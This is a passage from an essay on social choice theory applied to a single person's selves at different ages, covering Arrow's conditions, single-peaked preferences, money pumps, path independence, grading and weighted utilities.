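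Hurley rejected the single-profile theorems as well. According to Binder, she argued that the conditions they need conflict with supervenience in much the same way as unrestricted domain does. The assumption of variety is an obvious possible source of the conflict, because if the facts about the options fix how each criterion ranks them, we cannot simply assume that the options display whatever patterns a proof requires. Neutrality is also much stricter than supervenience. Supervenience allows two pairs of options to get different verdicts if they differ in any relevant fact, such as who is already poor, whereas neutrality allows this only if the criteria rank the two pairs differently.

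Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, call the dispute over the number of tables a red herring. Samuelson wanted an answer for one table, but he added that "it could be any one", so in effect he accepted an unrestricted domain. As Sen had pointed out, Samuelson rejected any required connection between the answers for different tables. The objection to neutrality applies to Arrow's theorem as well as those of 1976, because the expansion step in Arrow's proof, by which power over one pair spreads to every pair, is a form of neutrality. Arrow derived it from his other conditions, while Parks, Kemp and Ng assumed it. Anyone who rejects neutrality because of the chocolates must therefore give up one of the conditions that lead to it, and independence is the natural candidate. Samuelson seems to have missed this, since he went on praising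 independence.

Fleurbaey and Mongin also work out a rule that Samuelson had only sketched. Suppose Ana has a stock of money and free time to divide between her selves at 25 and 65, and each self cares only about her own share. For each self, we find the percentage of the whole stock that she would consider as good as her share. If this is 40 per cent at 25 and 55 per cent at 65, the division scores 40, the lower of the two, and higher scores are better. The rule uses only rankings and has no dictator. It breaks independence because it depends on how each self ranks her share against percentages of the whole stock, which may not be among the divisions being compared.

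### A scale that every self shares

Ana can keep independence if her rankings have enough in common. Suppose that at 65 she ranks the options P, H, T instead of P, T, H, and nothing else changes.

| Ana's age | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | T | H | P |
| 45 | H | P | T |
| 65 | P | H | T |

The house now beats travel two to one, with the votes of the 45- and 65-year-olds, and beats the pension two to one, with the votes of the 25- and 45-year-olds. The pension beats travel two to one, so the majority's ordering is H, P, T, and there is no longer a cycle.

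The three rows are now *single-peaked*, which means we can arrange the options along one line, here T, H, P, so that each self has a favourite and likes the other options less the further they lie from it on either side. With three options and no ties, this means that no self puts the middle option last. In Ana's original table each option comes last once, so no arrangement works. Dora, who chose cars by a majority of aspects, lost her ordering for the same reason. At first no aspect put car A last, but after a year of driving each car came last on one aspect.

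The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that if the rankings are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority voting always gives an ordering. The top option is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many voters' favourites to the left of hers as to the right. It beats any option further right because the median voter prefers it, and so does everyone whose favourite lies further left, since they like options less the further right they are of their own favourite. Together these voters are a majority. The same argument works for options on the left.

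Cycles cannot arise lower down either. For any three options, assuming no ties for simplicity, nobody ranks the middle option last, so everyone who prefers one outer option to the middle one ranks the other outer option last. If an outer option beats the middle one, a majority therefore ranks all three options in the same order, which rules out a cycle. If neither outer option beats the middle one, the middle one beats both, and there is again no cycle.

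Four of the six orderings without ties fit the line T, H, P, so there are 64 tables for Ana's three ages that fit it. On these 64, majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted domain. In the table above, the 45-year-old prevails on every pair, but she is not a dictator, because the 65-year-old would have been the median self if Ana had preferred the pension at 45 and the house at 65.

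With an even number of selves, the result may still not be an ordering. If we count only Ana at 25 and 45, for example, travel ties with both the house and the pension, but both selves prefer the house to the pension. In 1980, Hervé Moulin proposed adding a "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking. If Ana gave the phantom the ranking H, T, P, that would also be the result. The phantom cannot override the two selves when they agree, but its ranking needs its own justification because it belongs to no stage of her life.

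### When preferences drift with age

Single-peaked rankings arise naturally when voters care about the same feature of the options and differ only in how much of it they want. For Ana the feature might be security, which travel offers least and the pension offers most. If she wants little security at 25, a moderate amount at 45 and a great deal at 65, her rankings could easily be those in the revised table. Her original ranking at 65, which puts the house last, suggests that something else matters to her by then, such as the stairs in the house.

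The change need not be gradual. Ana could lose her taste for risk in a single week after an accident, and her rankings would still fit the line as long as she kept judging the options by security. If her favourite moves only one way along the line as she ages, the median self is the one in the middle of her life. This makes the rule easier to use at 25, because if she is confident that her later rankings will fit the line, she has to guess only what she will like best in middle age.

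After a religious conversion, a person's rankings may or may not remain single-peaked along the same line. Suppose the options, from least to most religious, are a life without religion, occasional churchgoing and a monastery. Someone who gradually becomes devout may just move her favourite from one end of this line to the other. But a convert who despises half-measures may rank the monastery first, no religion second and occasional churchgoing last, which is not single-peaked on this line because the middle option comes last.

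Addiction can have the same effect on preferences about drinking. A cautious 20-year-old might prefer not drinking to drinking moderately, and either to drinking heavily. At 30, when her social life revolves around bars, she might put moderate drinking first, heavy drinking second and abstinence last. At 40 she is addicted and puts heavy drinking first, but she would rather not drink at all than stop after one glass. Her three rankings have the same pattern as those in Ana's original table, so majority voting produces a cycle.

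Parenthood tends to add a new consideration. Someone who has always compared the city centre, a suburb and a village by how quiet they are may, as a parent, rank the village first because the grandparents live there, the centre second for its schools, and the suburb last. One such ranking need not cause a cycle, since the other selves may still outvote it, but Black's result no longer rules one out. If the choice itself determines whether the person becomes a parent, there is no fixed list of selves to which Black's result could apply.

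Reflection might make a person's rankings at different times fit a common line again. The encyclopedia cites work by David Miller, and by Christian List and John Dryzek, suggesting that discussion can bring a group's preferences closer to single-peakedness. A later study by List and others found that it sometimes does. A person can similarly reconsider her present ranking in light of what she expects to want later. Her past selves cannot take part in this, although she can reinterpret what they wanted.

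Other restrictions on the domain can work too, including one that Binder calls value overlap, but single-peakedness is much less useful when the options differ in more than one way. *Intradimensional single-peakedness and the multidimensional Arrow problem* considers voters who rank the options separately on each of several dimensions. Even if their rankings are single-peaked within every dimension, any procedure that meets conditions like Arrow's makes one dimension dominant. If Ana's selves judged the options by both security and sociability, their rankings could be single-peaked on each, and such a procedure would still make one of the two always prevail.

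Michel Le Breton and John Weymark, quoted in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017), reached a similar conclusion about the restrictions that are natural in economics. They found that these restrictions offer no satisfactory escape from Arrow's result unless the options lie along one dimension and preferences are single-peaked. Ana's options lie along one dimension only because she has to spend the whole inheritance on one thing. If she could divide it between travel, a house and a pension, she would have to choose two amounts, which would determine the third, and her options would no longer all fit on the line from travel to the pension.

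## Whether a person needs a single consistent ranking

If Ana's rankings do not fit along one line, she can still meet the other four conditions by giving up overall ordering and accepting her cycle. Arrow ruled this out because he thought a society's preferences should "reflect rational choice-making" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

In 1954 the economist James Buchanan objected that Arrow was treating a society as if it were a person. He argued that only individuals have ends, so only they can pursue ends rationally or irrationally. Voting and markets are procedures that individuals use, and he saw no reason to expect the results to resemble one person's preferences. He even saw some benefit in majority cycles, because they prevent any one majority from settling a question permanently.

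It is much harder to say this on Ana's behalf, because she is a single person. In *Individual Rationality in Social Choice*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Gordon Tullock write that there is no doubt about who has to be rational in private action, since the individual makes the choices and is also the one for whom they are made. If a committee votes in a circle, each member may still have consistent preferences and can attribute the cycle to the others, whereas Ana can't attribute hers to anyone else.

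Ana could try applying Buchanan's objection to herself, by claiming that her selves are the real choosers and that "Ana" is only a name for the procedure they use. This can't work for aspects, because an aspect such as freedom from upkeep doesn't choose anything. It works a little better for selves, but the overall preference Ana forms at 45 still has to guide what one self does at one time. Taking turns, which Buchanan liked about cycles, might suit choices she makes often, such as how to spend her Sundays, but it isn't possible with an inheritance she can spend only once.

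But a person has to give up about as much as a society does to be consistent. Plott, Little and Parks (1975), in *Individual Choice when Objects have "Ordinal" Properties*, considered one person choosing among objects that differ only in properties she can rank but not measure. They found, roughly, that if her choices are transitive, one property determines them, and the others matter only when two objects tie on that property. So Ana needs a good reason to want a single consistent ranking.

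### The money pump

The best-known reason for needing a consistent ranking is that other people can exploit a person whose preferences form a cycle. Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the argument in 1955. Their example is a man with three offers from a university: a full professorship at $5,000 a year, an associate professorship at $5,500 and an assistant professorship at $6,000. He goes by rank when the salaries are close and by salary when they are further apart, so he prefers full to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. The head of department can then keep moving him around the cycle, charging him a small sum for each move to a post he prefers.

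Suppose Ana has signed up for the pension but can still switch, and her adviser charges £100 for each change. She prefers the house to the pension, so she pays £100 to switch to the house. She prefers travel to the house, so she pays another £100 to switch to travel. She prefers the pension to travel, so she pays a third £100 to switch back. She now has the pension she started with and £300 less. She preferred every exchange she made, yet she is worse off by her own standards, and the adviser can offer her the same exchanges again.

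This assumes that Ana considers each offer by itself. Frederic Schick replied in 1986 that someone who notices where the offers are leading can stop accepting them. If Ana knows that the adviser will make exactly these three offers, she can reason backwards. If she holds travel when the third offer comes, she will take the pension. So accepting the second offer would leave her with the pension, and she prefers the house. She therefore accepts the first offer and declines the second, and has paid £100 for something she prefers to the pension.

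Unfortunately, foresight can also be what costs her the money. Johan Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), uses sequences like this one:

| Step | Ana can stop and take | Or she can |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | travel, for a fee of £100 | go on to step 2 |
| 2 | the house | go on to step 3 |
| 3 | either the pension or travel, with no fee | – |

At step 3 she would take the pension. Knowing this, she would take the house at step 2. Knowing that, too, she is in effect choosing at step 1 between the house and paying £100 for travel. If £100 is little enough to her, she pays it. Yet she could have had travel for free by waiting at steps 1 and 2 and choosing it at step 3.

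Ana could avoid this by resolving at the start to wait for the free travel and keeping to her plan. Edward McClennen defended this kind of resolute choice in 1990. But at step 3 she will prefer the pension, and will have to act against that preference because of her earlier decision. She might answer that her preference for the pension over travel applied only to a choice between those two, and that she never said what she wants when all three are available. I think this is the best of the replies, though it means that her pairwise preferences no longer determine what she should do.

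An ordinary change of mind can lose a person just as much money. Suppose Ana pays a fee at 25 to exchange a house for travel, and at 45, before she has travelled, pays another fee to switch back. She has the house she started with and has lost two fees, even though her ranking was consistent at each age. Discounting the future can cause similar reversals. The money pump argument is therefore about the preferences a person holds at one time, and is no reason for her selves at different ages to agree.

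### Choosing without an ordering

By 1963 Arrow had a different reason for wanting transitivity, one that does not depend on comparing society with a person. He argued that it makes the final choice independent of the path by which we reach it. Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, made this precise. Suppose we divide a long list of options into shorter lists, choose from each, and then choose again from among the winners. The choice is *path independent* if it does not matter how we made the division. If C(A) is what we choose from a menu A, and A ∪ B is the menu that combines A and B, this means that

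C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ C(B)).

Ana's majority preferences fail the test because her final choice depends on which pairs she compares first. If she splits her options into {T, H} and {H, P}, she travels, but if she splits them into {T, P} and {H, P}, she buys the house.

C is a *choice function*, which assigns to each menu the option or options a person would accept from it. Every ordering yields a choice function, but some choice functions don't come from any ordering. Suppose Ana uses the points rule and recalculates the points for each menu, giving three points for first place among three options and two for first place among two.

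| Menu | Total points from the three ages | Ana accepts |
|---|---|---|
| T, H | T 5, H 4 | T |
| H, P | H 5, P 4 | H |
| T, P | P 5, T 4 | P |
| T, H, P | 6 each | any of them |

She can always choose, and no single self dictates her choice. No ordering could produce these choices, because the first three form a cycle. The drawback is that withdrawing an option can change her choice among the rest. She would choose travel when all three options are open, but if the house were sold to someone else, she would choose the pension over travel. Changing the last row doesn't help, because whatever she chooses from all three options loses to another when only those two are left.

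Gibbard (2014), in *Social Choice and the Arrow Conditions*, traces Arrow's result mainly to two requirements, independence and what Gibbard calls "fixity". Independence means that the choice does not depend on preferences about unavailable options. Fixity means that a preference relation determines the choice and stays the same whatever options are available. Gibbard questions whether fixity is still justified if we accept Arrow's argument for independence. Ana's recounted points satisfy independence but not fixity.

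Giving up fixity is sometimes sensible. In a 1957 example from R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a diner in an unfamiliar restaurant orders salmon when the waiter offers salmon or steak. When he learns that the restaurant also serves snails and frogs' legs, he orders the steak instead, because a kitchen that serves those can probably cook a good steak. He has learned something about the steak from the longer menu. Ana learns nothing about travel or pensions from the sale of a house, so she has less reason to give up fixity.

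Ryan (2014), in *Path independent choice and the ranking of opportunity sets*, notes that a path-independent choice function need not come from any preference order. For example, a person might have two selves, one ranking the options T, H, P and the other P, H, T, and accept any option that at least one self ranks first among those available. She accepts both options from {T, H} and both from {H, P}, but from all three she accepts only T and P, because neither self ranks H first. No ordering produces these choices, because if H were as good as T and as good as P, she would also accept it from all three. Her choices are still path independent, because she ends up with the same options however she divides the menu before choosing among those she accepted from each part.

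Mark Aizerman and Andrey Malishevski proved in 1981 that for every path-independent choice function on a finite set of options, there is a list of orderings such that the person accepts exactly the options that come first in at least one of them. The result is attractive to anyone who thinks of a person as several selves, but path independence settles little. When this rule is applied to Ana's rankings at three ages, travel, the house and the pension are all acceptable, so it eliminates none of her options.

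### A veto for several selves

Another way to weaken the condition is to keep it for strict preferences and drop it for ties. A preference is *quasi-transitive* if x ranks above z whenever x ranks above y and y above z, but x need not tie with z when x ties with y and y with z. According to the encyclopedia, a complete quasi-transitive preference is enough for path independence. Sen showed in 1969 that quasi-transitivity is also compatible with all of Arrow's other conditions, though he did not expect anyone to like the rule he used to prove it.

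That rule puts x above y if at least one voter prefers x and none prefers y, and otherwise ranks them equally. In the longer table, where Ana could also open a shop, the house ranks above the shop because all her selves prefer the house. Travel ties with both the house and the shop because her selves disagree about each pair. At 45, for example, she would rather open the shop than travel. So travel ties with two options even though one of them ranks above the other.

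Schick had proposed this way out of Arrow's problem for societies. In *Intransitive social indifference and the Arrow dilemma* (2014, first circulated in 1969), Gibbard replies that it leads to a dilemma "as embarrassing as Arrow's". Under any rule that meets the remaining conditions, there is one group of voters, the oligarchs, who get their way whenever they all strictly prefer one option to another. If any one of them strictly prefers x to y, the overall preference cannot put y above x. Gibbard calls this a *liberum veto* oligarchy, after the right of a single deputy to block business in the old Polish parliament. A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member, while the oligarchy under Sen's rule includes every voter.

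In Ana's case the oligarchs might be her selves at 25 and 65. Her self at 45 would then have no effect on any comparison where either of the others has a strict preference, which seems hardly better than a dictatorship. She could make all three selves oligarchs, but the more oligarchs there are, the fewer pairs of options she has a preference between. If each oligarch were equally likely to favour either option in a pair, independently of the others, three would agree on one pair in four on average, and ten would agree on one pair in 512.

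A person may still want her conscience to be able to veto an action, whatever comfort and ambition recommend. Gibbard's oligarchs don't have that power. In the Polish parliament a veto left things as they were, but an oligarch's veto only produces a tie, which permits either option. If comfort prefers a lie and conscience prefers the truth, the two options tie and she may tell the lie. To make conscience effective, she has to add a rule that breaks ties in its favour, which makes conscience a dictator on every pair of options where it has a preference.

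### Parts with gaps in their own rankings

So far each part of the person has had a complete ordering. Joseph Raz pointed out that many people would think it inconsistent with being a parent to rank their child against a sum of money. As a parent, such a person deliberately leaves some pairs of options unranked. Binder (2014), in *Plural identities and preference formation*, proves three theorems about people whose parts each have transitive strict preferences but may leave any number of pairs unranked.

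The first theorem uses four conditions. The person's method must handle every list of such rankings. Its result must be transitive, though like them it may leave some pairs of options unranked. For any two options, at least one part must prevail when no other part ranks them. The method must also meet Binder's monotonicity condition, under which an overall preference survives changes that do not count against it. Because this condition applies to each pair separately, the theorem does not need a separate independence condition.

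With two or more parts and three or more options, these conditions give one part even more power than Arrow's dictator has. The person ranks any two options as this part does, and leaves them unranked if this part does, even if all her other parts agree on a ranking.

Suppose one part decided the ranking of travel and the house, a second decided the house and the pension, and a third decided the pension and travel. Together, they could produce Ana's cycle. To avoid this, one part must decide at least two of the pairs, and transitivity then lets it decide the third.

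A similar argument shows that a person must leave unranked any pair of options that the part in charge leaves unranked. Suppose enjoyment is in charge and doesn't rank travel against the house, but the other parts lead Ana to prefer travel. Suppose also that enjoyment ranks the pension above travel but doesn't rank the house against either, and that no other part ranks the pension against anything. Ana then prefers the pension to travel and travel to the house, so she must prefer the pension to the house. But no part of her ranks the pension against the house, and Binder proves that in such a case she cannot rank them either.

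A natural response is to share power among the parts, so that each part decides any pair of options that the others leave unranked. Binder's second theorem shows that with two or more parts and at least four options, even this modest principle leads to cycles. Ella, for example, is a musician and a parent with four job offers.

| Ella as | Prefers | Does not rank |
|---|---|---|
| a musician | the northern orchestra to the southern one; the southern school to the northern one | orchestras against schools |
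| a parent | the southern orchestra to the southern school; the northern school to the northern orchestra | jobs in different towns |

Ella's two parts never disagree about any pair of options. Yet if each part decides the pairs on which the other has no preference, she prefers the northern orchestra to the southern orchestra, the southern orchestra to the southern school, the southern school to the northern school, and the northern school to the northern orchestra. The theorem doesn't require independence, monotonicity or transitivity. I find this result more troubling than a cycle from counting votes, because Ella has not overruled anything she cares about.

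Binder's third theorem restores consistency by restricting the domain. *Value consistency* requires that if some part prefers x to y, and some part prefers y to z, then some part prefers x to z. Ella's table fails this because neither the musician nor the parent in her prefers the northern orchestra to the southern school. When a table meets the condition, a person can prefer x to y whenever some part does and no part prefers y to x. This is Sen's rule, except that it leaves options unranked where his ties them. The resulting preference is transitive, each part's preference decides when the other parts have none, and no part is a dictator. A second restriction, *value overlap*, which Binder modelled on one of Sen's, also guarantees transitivity.

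Value consistency requires less agreement among a person's selves than its name suggests. Ana's original table satisfies it because, for any two options, one of her selves prefers the first and another prefers the second. For the same reason, the rule leaves all three options unranked.

### Living with unranked options

Isaac Levi argued in *Hard Choices* (1986) that people often have to act before they have resolved a conflict among their values, and that they need not pretend to have a single ranking in the meantime. In his view, they should choose an option that is best by at least one ranking they still take seriously.

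Leaving two options unranked is different from being indifferent between them. If travel and the house were equally good, adding £100 to the travel money would make travel better. If Ana can't rank them, the extra £100 may well make no difference. Many large decisions seem more like this than like ties. Allowing unranked options does not avoid Arrow's problem, however. John Weymark showed in 1984 that if the overall preference must be transitive but may have gaps, and the other conditions stay in place, the result is again an oligarchy.

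Leaving options unranked can make Ana worse off when she has to act. Suppose she owns the house, follows the unanimous preferences of her three ages, and leaves everything else unranked. Her preferences don't rule out exchanging the house for travel, or travel for the shop. After both exchanges she has the shop, which she ranks below the house at every age. She would now pay a fee to get the house back, so the adviser can make money from gaps in her ranking as well as from cycles.

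Ana can protect herself by remembering what she has given up and never accepting anything she ranks below it. But then what she may do depends on her past. She must refuse the shop if she once owned the house, but she may take it if she has only ever held the travel money, even though her preferences are the same in both cases. People do live like this, and I don't think it is obviously irrational, but it means her preferences alone no longer explain her choices.

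David Kelsey (1986) instead used social choice theory to connect internal conflict with Herbert Simon's account of choice. Simon had argued that people "satisfice", meaning that they take an option that is good enough rather than look for the best one, and that this is rational. Kelsey argued that a person with several objectives may be unable to construct a transitive ordering from them, and may therefore have to use something like Simon's method. Whether she has to depends on the information she has.

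Ana might decide, for instance, that an option is good enough if at least two of her selves rank it first or second. All three of her options pass, so she takes the first that comes up and stops looking. Her choice violates path independence because it depends on which option happens to come up first. But the adviser can no longer make money from her, because she won't pay to exchange an option that is already good enough.

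### Inferring orderings from choices

If a person can choose without a single ordering, an observer might hope to find the several orderings behind her choices. In *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (2002), Gil Kalai, Ariel Rubinstein and Ran Spiegler considered a person who picks exactly one option from every menu. They asked how few orderings could explain her picks, if each pick must rank highest on its menu in at least one ordering.

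If a person chooses among n options, n − 1 orderings are always enough to explain her choices. Let z be any option she does not pick from the full menu. For each other option w, one ordering ranks w first and z second. If she picks w from some menu, the ordering with w first explains that choice. If she picks z, the menu must be missing some option, and the ordering that ranks the missing option first puts z above everything else on the menu.

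Two orderings can explain any set of choices among three options. Suppose Ana chooses by majority from each pair and takes travel when all three are available. Her orderings at 25 and 65 explain these choices, but so do her orderings at 25 and 45. Two other pairs of orderings also work, and each includes one that she has never held. An observer cannot tell from her choices which pair is right, or that there were three selves.

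The method is more informative when there are many options. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler also proved that as the number of options grows, the share of choice functions that need the maximum number of orderings approaches one. If two orderings explained a person's choices from all 1,023 possible menus of ten cars, this would be strong evidence of a simple structure, since almost any haphazard pattern of choices would need nine. Even then, she might not use those two orderings in her own thinking. They also don't predict what she will choose from a new menu on which they disagree, unless the observer knows when she uses each.

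Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti removed some of this freedom in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (2007) by having the person apply her rankings in a fixed sequence. Suppose Ana first discards travel whenever the pension is available, because the difference in security is too great, and then picks the remaining option she would enjoy most, ranking travel first, the house second and the pension third. She takes travel over the house, the house over the pension, and the pension over travel, as the majority of her selves would. From all three she takes the house, so an observer who sees her choose travel from the full menu can rule out this account of her, though not every two-step account.

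## Combining strengths of preference instead of rankings

The ways out so far use only the information that Arrow allowed, which is one ranking for each of Ana's ages. Ana probably knows more than that. At 45 she may remember how badly she wanted to travel at 25, and she may suspect that at 65 she will hardly care whether she travels or buys a house. Some rules that use such knowledge about the strength of her preferences meet versions of all five conditions.

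### What the other options reveal

The points rule gets a little of this information out of the rankings themselves. Its usual name is the Borda count, after Jean-Charles de Borda, a contemporary of Condorcet, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to Ramon Lull in the thirteenth century. With three options, we can give two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. (The earlier version, with three, two and one, only adds the same amount to every total.) Suppose Ana's selves disagreed much less than they do in her original table:

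| Ana's age | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | T | H | P |
| 45 | H | T | P |
| 65 | H | T | P |

The house gets five points, travel four and the pension none. If at 25 she had instead ranked travel first, the pension second and the house third, the house would lose a point and tie with travel at four each, although no self would have changed its ranking of the house against travel.

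This breaks independence, but it has some justification. At 25, Ana now ranks another option between travel and the house, which is some evidence that she prefers travel by a wider margin than before. Pettigrew defends the Borda count on this ground, arguing that the overall comparison of two options depends only on the selves' attitudes to those two, and that the positions of the other options are evidence of how strong those attitudes are.

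He also points out that this evidence is poor, because the count treats every step in a ranking as equally large. Ben's way of choosing a car had the same problem. The count can even give a weak preference more weight than a strong one, if the person with the weak preference ranks more options between the two being compared.

The count also depends on how finely Ana divides her options. Suppose she lists three kinds of pension instead of one, ranks all three between travel and the house at 25, and puts them all at the bottom at 45 and 65. Travel now beats the house by ten points to eight, even though only the list has changed.

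Marc Fleurbaey recommends a more limited use of the other options. Under *weak independence*, the overall preference between two options may depend only on how each voter ranks them and on which other options each voter finds exactly as good as one of the two. The rule for dividing money and free time between Ana's selves meets this condition, because it scores a share by the percentage of the whole stock that a self finds equally good. Listing an option three times would not change the result. But the rule works only if the range of options is fine enough to include an exact equivalent for each share, and a choice between travel, a house and a pension doesn't offer such a range.

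### Grades

Ana could also grade each option as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible. A grade conveys more than a place in a ranking, since the best of three options may still be terrible, but it does not measure how much she likes the option.

| Ana's age | Travel | House | Pension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | excellent | good | poor |
| 45 | poor | excellent | acceptable |
| 65 | acceptable | poor | excellent |
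| Median | acceptable | good | acceptable |

An option's median is the middle of its three grades when they are listed from best to worst. If Ana ranks the options by their medians, the house comes first and the other two tie.

This rule meets all of Arrow's conditions once we restate them for grades. It produces an ordering for every table because the grades come in a fixed order. If every self gives x a higher grade than y, x has the higher median. The comparison of travel with the house depends only on the grades for those two. No self is a dictator, because the other two can overrule any one of them. For example, if Ana at 25 grades travel excellent and the house good, while her other two selves do the reverse, the house has the higher median.

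Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki showed in 2007 that grading offers this escape, and developed a refinement of median grading called majority judgment. They insisted that voters must share a common language of grades. Michael Morreau published a result in 2016, reported in the encyclopedia, that explains why. If voters may have very different thresholds for awarding a grade, a table of grades contains no more information than the corresponding table of rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies. If Ana at 25 had felt just as she does in the table but marked everything one grade lower, all three medians would be "acceptable", and the house would lose its lead.

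The same grade from the same person may mean different things at different times, because people's standards change. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards, and the finished book would meet the standards she has now but not the ones she would have then. If she later grades it "poor", she can't tell from the grade alone whether she has come to care less for that kind of book or cares for it as much as ever but has become harder to impress.

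### Adding utilities

A *cardinal utility* is a numerical measure of preference in which the sizes of differences carry meaning. Suppose Ana's selves have these utilities, which fit her original rankings:

| Ana's age | Travel | House | Pension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| 45 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 65 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 13 | 16 | 15 |

The house has the highest total. The usual way to find such numbers is to ask about gambles, a method that goes back to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. We give a self's best option 10 and her worst 0. If Ana at 25 finds the house as good as a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of travel and a 40 per cent chance of the pension, the house gets 6.

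We chose the numbers 10 and 0, but we could multiply a whole row by any positive number, or add any number to it, and it would describe the same preferences. For example, we could write Ana's row at 65 as 6, 0 and 20. The pension would then win with 25, against 16 each for travel and the house. If we instead halve her row at 45, travel wins with 13, against 12.5 for the pension and 11 for the house. We can't use the totals to choose between the options until we know how the scales of the three selves compare.

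Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that no rule for combining the selves' utilities meets Arrow's conditions if those utilities are cardinal but not comparable between selves. Without comparability, a rule must return the same ordering however we rescale each self's utilities. The result holds even if independence lets the comparison of two options depend on the selves' utilities for those two, and not just on their rankings.

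We can see why from Ana's table. If each of her selves ranks travel and the house in the same order in another table, we can rescale each row of Ana's table until its numbers for those two options match the other table's. For example, subtracting 6 and dividing by 4 turns the 10 and 6 at 25 into 1 and 0, and then multiplying by 1,000 gives 1,000 and 0. This rescaling doesn't change the overall ordering. The two tables now have the same utilities for travel and the house, so by independence the rule must rank those options the same way in both. The rule therefore uses only each self's ranking of travel and the house to order the two, and Arrow's theorem applies to it.

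The proof suggests two remedies, which are to find out how the selves' scales compare or to relax independence. At 25, the gap between travel and the house is two fifths of the gap between travel and the pension, however we rescale the row. A rule could use this ratio only if it let the pension affect the comparison of travel with the house, which independence forbids.

If Ana can compare utilities across her selves, she does not have to add them up. She could instead use a rule in the spirit of John Rawls's difference principle and first compare how the worst-off self does under each option. That self gets 0 under every option, so she then compares the next worst-off self, who gets 6 from the house, 5 from the pension and 3 from travel. This rule also favours the house.

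### Comparing one's own selves

Arrow doubted that comparisons between different people's minds have any meaning. Pettigrew replies that, at least between one person's selves, the strength of a desire is a real quantity with its own effects. A stronger desire leads to deeper disappointment when we don't get what we want, and makes us accept larger risks to get it. If he is right, there is a fact about whether Ana wanted to travel at 25 more than she will want a pension at 65, though she still has to discover it.

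The economist John Harsanyi proposed using empathy to compare the strengths of people's preferences. We imagine being Ben in one situation and Camille in another, and ask which we would prefer. Ana at 45 could likewise ask whether she would rather be herself at 25 and unable to travel, or herself at 65 without a pension. She can remember being 25 but can only imagine being 65. Pettigrew notes that people worry most about decisions such as becoming a parent, where it is hard to imagine the later self accurately. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* that imagining the later self accurately is impossible in such cases.

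Another method is to look for things that a person values equally before and after a change. Jacob Ross suggested something similar for comparing moral theories. Aneri, who may train as a police officer, would presumably still prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla by the same amount. If each flavour had the same utility for her before and after the training, those two fixed points would put both selves' utilities on one scale, much as the freezing and boiling points of water define a temperature scale.

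But once Aneri has joined the police, eating chocolate ice cream means eating it as a police officer, and by then she values being a police officer more than she does now, so the utility of eating the ice cream has risen. The difference in utility between chocolate and vanilla has stayed the same, which gives her two selves a common unit but not a common zero.

A common unit is enough when the list of selves is fixed, because moving one self's zero adds the same amount to every option. It is not enough for Aneri, whose later self depends on which job she takes. Suppose she gives equal weight to her present self and to the later self she would have in each job:

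| Job | Present self | Later self in that job | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation officer | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Police officer | 2 | 7 | 4.5 |

Conservation has the higher average, so it wins. But if we move the zero point on the later police officer's scale so that her 7 becomes 11, police work averages 6.5 and wins instead. The change affects only the average for police work, because this later self exists only if Aneri joins the police.

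Pettigrew therefore proposes *matching intervals*. As a police officer, Aneri might judge that she values police work more than she used to, and that the increase equals the difference in value she used to see between two other outcomes. Two such judgements fix both the unit and the zero. They are less demanding than judging how strong each desire is in absolute terms. But each one compares a present attitude with a past one, so anyone who doubts that such comparisons are possible will not accept the method. Aneri also has to choose before her later self exists, so she can only guess what that self would judge.

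### When the selves disagree about the comparisons

Even if Ana imagines her other selves accurately, her selves may disagree about how to compare themselves with one another. Philosophers call a preference between being one person in one situation and being another person in another an *extended preference*. Harsanyi claimed that everyone has the same extended preferences, which would settle how well off different people are. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, start from the more likely assumption that these preferences differ from person to person. Someone then has to combine the different rankings into one, which is the kind of problem Arrow studied.

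The same happens with Ana. Three ages and three options make nine cases, such as being 25 with a house or being 65 with a pension, and each of her selves can rank all nine. At 25 she may think a youth without travel is worse than an old age without a pension, and at 65 she may think the opposite. She wanted comparisons between her selves to combine their rankings of the options, but to get those comparisons she must combine their rankings of the nine cases.

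Matthew Adler has proposed that one case is at least as good as another only if every extended ranking agrees. Greaves and Lederman object that when the rankings are diverse, this leaves a vast number of cases that we cannot compare. For Ana, it would leave open exactly those comparisons on which her selves disagree. They also prove a variant of Arrow's theorem from assumptions that are weaker than Arrow's and, they think, more plausible for extended preferences. They consider three possible responses. They reject limiting the rankings that can occur, and they also reject giving up quasi-transitivity. They recommend giving up independence, although they think other objections to extended preferences are fatal anyway.

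Ana could avoid the problem by using only the extended ranking she holds when she decides. This would not make her present self a dictator over the options. At 45, she might prefer the house but take the pension because she judges that her need at 65 is the most pressing. However, her present self would decide how much every other self's wishes count. This is hard to avoid, since no other self is there to judge.

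### Pettigrew's weighted average

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew assumes that a person can put her selves on a common scale, and then combines them by a weighted average. A person should choose the option a with the highest value of

V(a) = Σₛ P(s) × [α₁U₁(a, s) + … + αₙUₙ(a, s)].

Here s is a way the world might turn out, including which selves the person will have, and P(s) is the probability she now assigns to s if she chooses a. Uᵢ(a, s) is the utility that self i gives to the outcome of a in s, and αᵢ is that self's weight. The weights add up to 1 and may vary with s.

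The formula averages the selves' utilities but uses only the present self's beliefs. Pettigrew's reason is that beliefs share the aim of getting the facts right. If Ana has taken account of all her evidence, including what she knows of her other selves' opinions, none of them can complain that she relied on her own best estimate, though they could complain if she relied only on her own wants.

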